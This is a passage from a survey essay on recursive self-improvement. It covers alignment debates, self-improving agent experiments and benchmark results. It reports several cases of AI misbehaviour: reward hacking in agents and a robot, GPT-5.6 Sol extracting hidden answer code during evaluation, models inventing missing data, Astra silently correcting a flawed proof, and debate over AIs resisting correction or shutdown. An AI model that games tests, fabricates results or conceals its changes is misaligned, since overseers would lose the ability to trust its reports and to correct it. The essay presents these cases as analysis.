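A more serious objection concerns training a powerful system on those verdicts. A judge that is good enough for everyday questions may not be good enough as a target for a system that searches for plans the judge will approve. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one terrible plan in a million. It will almost certainly reject all of them if people show it ten terrible plans, but if an AI searches through a billion, about a thousand will pass. The result therefore depends more on the judge's rare mistakes as the search becomes more powerful.

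This objection doesn't refute Barnett's narrower claim, which is only that the specification problem became easier. It also applies fully only if developers build a system that searches for the highest possible score. A system that drafts a few ordinary plans and then gets a second opinion demands much less of the judge. But the objection does mean that an average person's level of judgement would not be enough for every design.

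### Whether human concepts lead to human motives

Bensinger's argument assumed that programmers would write an AI's goal before it understood them. Language models, however, learn concepts of helpfulness and honesty from human writing before developers train them to be helpful and honest. In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this order makes such concepts more likely to shape a model's motivations.

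He uses it to question the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. It had to use substitutes, such as a desire for sex. AI developers are not limited in this way, because a concept of honesty is available early in training.

Carlsmith does not think this guarantees human motives. A model can know what honesty is and be indifferent to it, as Bensinger said. Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look very strange if people could see them clearly. Some of the reasoning researchers have recorded from models gives him the impression of an alien mind. He also accepts that researchers who look inside models may be more likely to find concepts that people recognise than unfamiliar ones. He thinks that early understanding makes human-like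 motives more likely, but that nobody knows by how much.

Understanding might also change a system's motives later, when it thinks about them. Jilk argues this from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which states that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Jilk infers that a self-improving AI can't be sure a successor will keep its goals. The AI therefore has to decide how much change it can accept, which its existing goals don't determine. Jilk concludes that it will have to question its own values, using concepts much like those people use.

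Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular ones, as Jilk acknowledges. His conclusion that the AI would have something to think about is still reasonable and resembles Salib's argument that an AI would hesitate to build a successor. But an AI that reconsiders its values has to judge them by some standard, and Jilk gives no reason to expect that standard to be a human one. He claims only that such reflection offers some comfort.

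In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could in principle build an AI that understands "do what we mean" and wants exactly that. Developers would not have to list every human value, because the AI could work them out. But Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods are far too crude to produce such a goal, and that even if an AI had this goal at first, it would probably lose it once it began to reflect on and modify itself.

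### Where the sides still differ

Loosemore, Bensinger, Yudkowsky, Barnett and Carlsmith all expect that a superintelligence could work out what people want. They disagree on three points about its motives.

**Whether training picks out the right goal.** A system that understands people well can represent "be honest" and "say what the raters will believe is honest" equally simply. The two goals lead to the same answers whenever the raters can detect a lie, so training on those cases does not favour one over the other. Better understanding makes both goals easier to represent, but it does not obviously help the right one more. Carlsmith's point about early concepts gives some reason for optimism, because a model may learn honesty early in training, before it can model its raters in detail, though nobody has shown that the concept a model learns first is the one it ends up pursuing.

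**Evidence from good behaviour.** Optimists take the generally good behaviour of language models as evidence that training gives them roughly the intended motives. Pessimists answer that even a system with quite different aims would behave well if that earned it rewards. Carlsmith objects that pessimists often count bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour there as evidence that it is easy. He is right that both should count. But the most informative situations, in which a system could get what it was trained to seek by doing something its developers would forbid, are rare in ordinary use.

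Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence whose values almost matched human values would still be a catastrophe. They imagine one that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so repeats the same best day for ever. They also consider an AI that cares a little about "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, and so destroy humanity the first time someone wished for that. Or it might count nematode worms as people, and build a paradise for them because there are so many. They argue that if an AI acts kindly 95 per cent of the time, that does not mean it has 95 per cent of human kindness.

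Carlsmith accepts this for an AI that pursues some long-term outcome as hard as it can, but he denies that anyone has to build one. Developers could aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, lie to their overseers or resist being shut down. Such a system would only need to reject those options in the situations it actually meets, even if it didn't share human values exactly. He compares it to an image classifier that is reliable enough to use even though pictures designed to fool it can cause mistakes no person would make.

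Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI's willingness to be corrected matters more than a perfect list of values. They doubt that this willingness would last, because an AI that lets people change its goals becomes less able to achieve the goals it has now. They expect the willingness to become harder to maintain as the AI becomes more capable. Carlsmith is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could then help people make the next ones safe. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have alien motives, and thinks people should move away from doing so as quickly as they can.

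## Experiments with systems that improve themselves

The mathematical models depend on how much each improvement contributes to the next, which experiments can measure directly, at least on a small scale. Researchers have built many systems that improve some part of themselves. These systems differ in what they are allowed to change and in who or what decides whether a change was an improvement.

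### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2007, is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. It makes a change only after proving mathematically that the change is beneficial, so it doesn't need a separate judge to evaluate the change.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang explain that Schmidhuber's design for a self-improving machine avoids an endless regress because a single theorem covers every level of improvement at once. The levels are the machine's code, its method of improving that code, its method of improving that method, and so on.

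Nobody has built a Gödel machine at scale because it is almost never possible to prove that a useful change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that considers adding a tool for running tests. The tool might help, or it might confuse the language model inside the agent, depending on how developers trained the model and what tasks it receives. A proof would need an exact description of the model, its training and its tasks, which nobody has. There is also a theoretical limit, related to Rice's theorem, that no general procedure can always tell whether a change is an improvement. A Gödel machine built around a language model would therefore avoid bad changes but hardly ever improve itself.

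### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. It starts with a single coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
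3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and then more if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The system changes only the code around the language model. The model, the archive and the rule for picking parents stay the same. Each new version is scored on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with automatic scoring. The experiments used SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix real problems in open-source software, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

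After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes to the agent were sensible but not startling. The first agent could only view or replace a whole file, while its descendants could view chosen lines and replace specific text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best.

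Two comparisons show which parts of the design mattered. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, even after better agents existed. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In the other, there was no archive and each change built on the latest working version, so one bad change held back everything after it. The archive was useful because the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

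The gains carried over to another model. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the one that had evolved there. The gains transferred much less well in the other direction, with the Polyglot agent scoring 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, against 20.0 for the original.

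The design assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible, because modifying itself is a coding task, but it is not always true. The designers of a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do. Their system therefore evaluates an agent by the performance of all its descendants, as described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

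Zhang, Hu and colleagues stopped their run after 80 rounds and do not know whether the system would have kept improving in a longer one. They expect the language model to limit improvement, since better code can only make better use of what the model can already do. They suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training program and produce a new model, but they did not try this because of the cost.

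### AlphaEvolve and Google's infrastructure

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves other programs instead of its own code. A language model proposes changes to a program, a fixed automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output contributing to AI development.

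Google used several of AlphaEvolve's discoveries in its computing infrastructure, including faster code for multiplying matrices, a better way of scheduling jobs in data centres, and a simpler circuit for the chips that run AI. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network, so faster code for it lowers the cost of training Google's next models. A later version of AlphaEvolve could then run on one of those models.

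This loop is complete but slow, because AlphaEvolve doesn't improve until Google has trained a new model, a kind of delay Ord calls generation time. The gains from any one part are also limited, so the loop would keep needing new parts to speed up. Researchers have since applied similar methods to other parts of AI development. One system, POISE, searches for new algorithms for training language models.

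### AIDE² and the problem of lucky scores

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most careful experiments of that year. The system, AIDE², has an inner loop in which a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, within a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The system grades each new version of the research agent using data that the agent has no access to, and keeps the rewrite only if the grade beats the previous best. The language models, the tasks and the budget stay the same throughout.

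In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, the last at step 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

Seven accepted rewrites are weaker evidence than they seem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what would happen if none of the rewrites made any real difference and scores varied only by chance. The second score would have a one in two chance of being the highest so far, the third a one in three chance, and so on. For 99 rewrites, the expected number of new records is:

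1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Two further runs of AIDE² kept two and four rewrites, no more than this calculation would give. The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that the errors in the scores are independent, but it shows that a count of accepted changes is weak evidence of improvement.

The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run. It also did less reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what the score was meant to measure. On a separate set of tasks, its reward-hacking rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the engineers' agent.

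However, in the main run the engineers' agent rewrote the improved agents, which did no rewriting themselves, so the run could not have shown improvement speeding up. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately by having one of the improved agents do the rewriting. They ran it and the engineers' agent three times each from the same start. The two ended at 0.780 and 0.782, a difference too small to mean anything, and more runs would have cost too much.

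A robotics experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe shows how a self-improvement loop can fail when its evaluator is faulty. The system accepted a new skill only after several tests, including one on a task it had not practised. Over 123 rounds it repeatedly accepted changes but never completed the task it was meant to learn. Its evaluator counted a reach as successful if the robot got within a certain distance of the target, and the system learned to stop exactly at that distance. People also had to repair the system about twice for every skill it accepted.

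### Systems that learn from their own output

The simplest loops change only a model's draft answer or its notes. When a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer, the revisions often stop helping after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they can make the answer worse. Chen, Wang and Qu report an experiment in which models from three companies criticised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent. One outside check in the third round was enough to raise that amount again. Notes that a model writes for later use may not help either. On the SkillsBench benchmark, instructions written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while instructions written by language models made no measurable difference.

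Self-training goes further by changing the model's weights. In a method called STaR, the model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and developers keep only the attempts whose answers match an answer key. They train the model on those attempts, then repeat the process with the same problems and answer key.

STaR can work even though the model writes all the text, because the answer key adds information. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten. Comparing its answers with the answer key identifies the correct attempt, which the model could not do alone. Training on that attempt makes similar reasoning more likely next time. A problem the model never solves adds nothing to the training data.

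Later systems do without some of these fixed parts. In R-Zero and Absolute Zero, a model starts with no human-written tasks and sets its own problems. One part of the system learns to set problems at the limit of what the other can solve, and both improve together. Chen, Wang and Qu find that this kind of self-play works remarkably well where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding.

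Replacing the checker with the model's own judgement is riskier. In a self-play experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, the share of answers that the model's judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at 20 per cent. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so checking the answers with another AI would not have helped much.

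A reliable checker does not guarantee steady progress either. In one study of training on programming problems, the success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the programs were graded by running real tests. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that the training process itself can be unstable, even when nothing is wrong with the reward.

### Model collapse and how to avoid it

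A more general worry is model collapse, the loss of variety and quality in models that train on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported it in *Nature* in 2024. Rare things disappear first, and each generation loses a little more. If a phrase occurs once in every ten thousand sentences, a model that writes a thousand sentences will probably not use it, and a new model trained only on those sentences will have no examples of it.

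Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a tiny share of synthetic data in training can cause collapse, meaning that adding more data stops improving the model. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang consider this a limit on self-improvement that would apply even to a system that understood its own workings perfectly. Hector Zenil argues more generally that a system will degenerate if the share of outside information in its training shrinks towards zero.

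These results are a serious problem for a system that trains on whatever it produces, but developers can instead keep mixing in human data or add only tested output to the training set, as STaR does. One study found that self-play depends on two separate controls, one on what enters the training data and one that ties the reward to reality. If either fails, training normally collapses. Other researchers have traced collapses in reasoning models to an unbalanced set of problems and to overlong reasoning, both of which can be fixed. Image generators can also learn from their own pictures if developers keep errors from building up.

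The two sets of findings are compatible, because closed loops degrade while loops with enough outside information can continue. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that nobody knows how much is enough. The need for outside information matters for the first premise because the easiest kind to get comes from programs that check answers. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) looked at 45 self-improving systems and found that 31 depended on targets a machine could check. So Ord's warning that progress may level off where no program can score the answer also applies to self-training.

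### Agents that carry out AI research

AI could also improve itself by doing the research that leads to its successors. The closest published attempt that Chen, Wang and Qu found is A-Evolve-Training. Over several weeks, this system ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). It proposed changes to the data and the training method, launched the runs, read the results and decided which changes to keep. Nobody intervened during its four rounds. The model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

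During the run, the system detected that its development score was reaching record highs without any improvement on the leaderboard, and it began to treat a high development score as a reason to doubt a change. This self-correction was impressive, but it depended on the leaderboard, an external measure that the system checked as it worked. People had also chosen the system's goal and the range of things it could try. Its developers do not claim that it achieved recursive self-improvement.

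Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a task the company gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

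The task shows that newer models are much better at one kind of work that goes into building their successors, but two things limit what it shows about self-improvement. The human figure is the time people take to reach a fourfold speed-up, and it doesn't show how far they could get in a month. A 52-fold speed-up on a small piece of starting code also doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast, because engineers have already spent years optimising the code that trains them.

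In another experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2026, agents powered by Claude studied how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in alignment. Success can be measured as the share of the gap recovered between the weak model's own score and the score the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would have recovered half the gap.

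Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in around a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments themselves and shared their findings with one another. If the researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours, so the comparison was uneven. The result still suggests that a company can buy a lot of this kind of research quite cheaply.

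Anthropic adds that the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The second caveat is more important. Agents can try hundreds of ideas and see which ones work once someone has defined a good score, but much research has no such score.

AI systems do worse when experts have to judge the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished conference papers. In two case studies, the agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and these researchers may prefer their own approach, but they know the questions unusually well, so their verdict is hard to dismiss.

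Larger tests support the same conclusion. In ResearchArena, agents carried out whole research projects. An automated reviewer that read only the finished papers rated the best agent's work as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Reviewers who also examined the code and data were less impressed. In another test, seven leading models received tasks where the only honest answer was that the work could not be done. All seven invented data when it was missing, though some admitted doing so. A company that let such systems run its research unsupervised could end up building on false results.

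### Whether improved systems are better at improving

Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a **swap test** to check whether a system is getting better at improving itself. Researchers give an earlier and a later version of the improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compare what they produce. A rising score does not show that the improver is getting better, because gains may also grow when an earlier change happens to leave something easy to fix. Gains may also shrink near the top of a benchmark even if the system is becoming a better improver.

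The Darwin Gödel Machine has not shown that its later agents are better than its earlier ones at improving the same agent. Its improved agents did better than those from a run in which the original agent made every change, which shows that it helps to let the improver change during a run. But the two runs soon had different agents to work on, so the improvers were not compared on the same task.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 26 of them, the researchers claim to have produced a better improver, but only four of those include a swap test with equal budgets:

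- In MetaRSI, the original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points and the updated one by 7.2.
- In Sivia, an updater that had learned from experience did better than the initial one when both revised the same skill.
- In MASS, a model that had been through one round of improvement was better than its predecessor at designing workflows. Other AI models judged this, and the system made no progress on two benchmarks that ran actual tests.
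- In STOP, a program that improves other programs was applied to itself. The new version was better when it used GPT-4, but not when it used GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, two weaker models.

The MetaRSI result is probably the clearest evidence that one gain can make the next one larger, since the updated improver achieved almost 50% more than the original. The STOP result suggests that this may depend on how capable the underlying model is, which would help explain why earlier attempts failed.

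The tests of MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS each cover a single step. The STOP test measured the improver after every iteration, but its results were mixed. For acceleration to sustain itself, each update would have to help with the next enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. None of the four tests shows this. Two other studies compared several successive improvers from the same starting point, and the later ones did better, but neither study stated that the improvers had equal budgets. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes the natural next experiment, in which the updated improver revises itself and researchers compare the result with a version made without the improver's latest knowledge. This experiment is harder with a system that stores its knowledge in its weights, because restoring the old weights also changes the system that the improver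 is working on.

Some sceptics go further and say that these loops always stall. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims that every experiment designed to test self-improvement has shown modest gains over one or two cycles, followed by a plateau. His main example is a pair of OpenAI models that reason at length before answering, which is not self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine, published six months before his paper, is a counterexample, and AIDE² was still finding improvements near the end of its run.

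He is right about many systems, though. DataFoundry, which improves training data, did best after two rounds, and a third cut its score on financial tasks from 66.1 to 58.3. ECG-RSI kept reducing its errors on the data that guided it, but its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38. In a benchmark of self-improvement loops, 78 per cent of the searches that continued past their best score ended with a worse one.

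Most of these experiments were unlikely to show an acceleration even if one were possible, because the agents that rewrite their own code don't change the language model they run on, and few loops run for more than a few weeks. An AI company can also train a new model and repeat the process with it. The experiments show that systems can improve parts of themselves, and occasionally become better at doing so, but they don't show how far the process would go if the model improved too.

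## Tests of AI performance against people

A system can improve greatly and still be worse than people, so the second premise, that AI would vastly exceed human ability, needs evidence that compares AI with people. The clearest evidence comes from board games. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion in 1997. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, while the best programs now have ratings of about 3,600. On the Elo scale, that gap means odds of roughly 60 to one in the program's favor, but this figure is approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without any human games. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that the program played itself millions of times and within days could defeat earlier versions that had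 already beaten the best human players.

This proves little about general ability. A board game has fixed rules and a clear result, and a program can easily play it millions of times. Most work has none of these features, and AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. But games are very useful as tests because people can see who won without knowing the best move. A program's rating can therefore keep rising long after the program has passed every human player.

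### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon compares language models with people by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
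2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for attempts that won by cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It can be written as:

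P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For P to be 80 per cent, (t/h)^b has to be ¼. If b is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, and if b is 0.5, it is a sixteenth. A system with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and a b of 1 would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a 4-hour task, but a 99 per cent chance only on ten-minute tasks. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

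GPT-4 had a horizon of a few minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It has so few tasks of that length that one or two extra successes can change the estimate by many hours.

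A model with a horizon of 16 hours cannot necessarily do everything a professional does in two days. The people METR timed were new to each task, and somebody who knew the project would often be faster. The horizon is also an average of very uneven results. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

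The tasks are also tidier than most work, since each has complete instructions and a result that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the whole result had to be good, not just the part the program checked. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer. Horizons had grown exponentially there too, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

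### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three very different horizons, depending on how it counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
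|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the interval extends to nearly six years of full-time work. METR considers none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research.

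### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 6 per cent of it, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a question on a forecasting site. Epoch later reported 13 per cent for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed 98 per cent for its new flagship model in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

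The last two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a second version, released in June 2026, fixed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7. Some of the rise from 38 to 98 per cent may therefore come from better problems, since a model gets no credit for a right answer if the listed one is wrong. But the errors can't explain most of the rise, because 31 of the original problems needed no correction and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved only 18 of the 48 it was tested on.

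OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of those 48 problems, with their solutions. If its models had memorised the solutions, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch kept back. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse, solving 25 per cent of the 28 and 55 per cent of the 20. There are too few problems for the difference to mean much, but the results give no sign that GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised the solutions. They do not show whether Astra had memorised them.

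### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a system learns something new. It comes from ARC Prize, an organisation co-founded by François Chollet, who had argued that an intelligence explosion was implausible. The test consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent, and by July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 per cent.

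ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores for September, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The lower score came from the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With these features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning setting at "none", so memory seems to have mattered more than extra thinking.

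The standard harness is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models, and scores on it rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months. The higher score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing the game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more moves than people even once it could solve the games. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level was the median among those who completed it, out of about 500 members of the public. Astra therefore learned these games faster than a typical person, but this does not show that it can outdo the best people at everything. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and goals,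 unlike most of the world.

### Why an answer key sets a ceiling

Once a model scores close to 100 per cent, the test can no longer measure how good it is. An answer key contains only what its authors know, so a system slightly better than them and one a thousand times better would both get full marks. But if 5 of the 100 answers in the key are wrong, a solver who never makes a mistake scores 95, and one who shares the authors' mistakes scores 100.

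Small tests make this worse. Two of the 43 corrected Tier 4 problems are public, and Epoch scores models on the other 41. Astra's score of 98 per cent means that it missed one. By the usual statistical methods, its true success rate on problems of the same kind could be anywhere from 87 to almost 100 per cent. Another model that solved all 41 might be no better than Astra, or far better.

The time horizon has a similar ceiling. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to finish it, so the horizon cannot include work that is beyond people. METR could add longer tasks, but to time a month-long task it would have to pay several people for a month each.

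A test without this ceiling needs a way to recognise a good answer without already having one. Games do this by making players compete. The task in which Anthropic's models speed up a training program has no top score, because only the hardware limits how fast the code can run. Forecasts of future events also work, since the outcomes eventually become known, although chance limits how accurate anyone can be.

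Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given 600-digit number may be hopelessly slow, but anyone with a computer can multiply two candidates to check whether they are right. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can verify. Mathematicians have seriously tried to solve these problems, so a system that solves one has done something that no person had done.

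### OpenAI's mathematical results

OpenAI has made the largest attempt at unsolved problems so far. On 8 September 2026, it announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Whether they can is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

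On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. One manuscript shows that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver of the region where zeros might lie.

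No group of experts could read all of this quickly, so many of the papers come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A Lean check is very strong evidence that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem and that the proof in the code matches the one in the written paper.

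The second of these checks has found discrepancies, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* how easily they arise. They gave Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put this proof into Lean, Astra used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Lean's acceptance therefore did not show that the original proof was correct.

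Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five, so the Lean version proves something weaker by a slightly different route. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. This matters more than the mismatch for judging AI's ability, because a correct proof in code is an achievement even if the written account is unreliable.

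The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman raises a different reservation in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He points out that OpenAI's solution adds a specially designed outside force to the fluid. He considers this version much more questionable than the one without an outside force, although the official problem allows both.

### How far outsiders have checked the results

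By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the October proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Only 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The evidence for the zeta function result was stronger. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for error, and an outsider had repeated the check.

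How the model found the proofs is less certain than whether they are correct. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told reporters to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model. One reason for caution is that after OpenAI announced ten results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

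Later results have been checked more closely. On 26 October, OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the theory behind much of particle physics is mathematically sound. A committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed on 10 November that the Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, and that OpenAI had not released it.

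The best-checked result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November after working on it with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the 17-million-line proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then supplied steps that went beyond his own command of the subject. Because they worked together, the result does not show what Claude could have done alone.

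### What an unsolved problem measures

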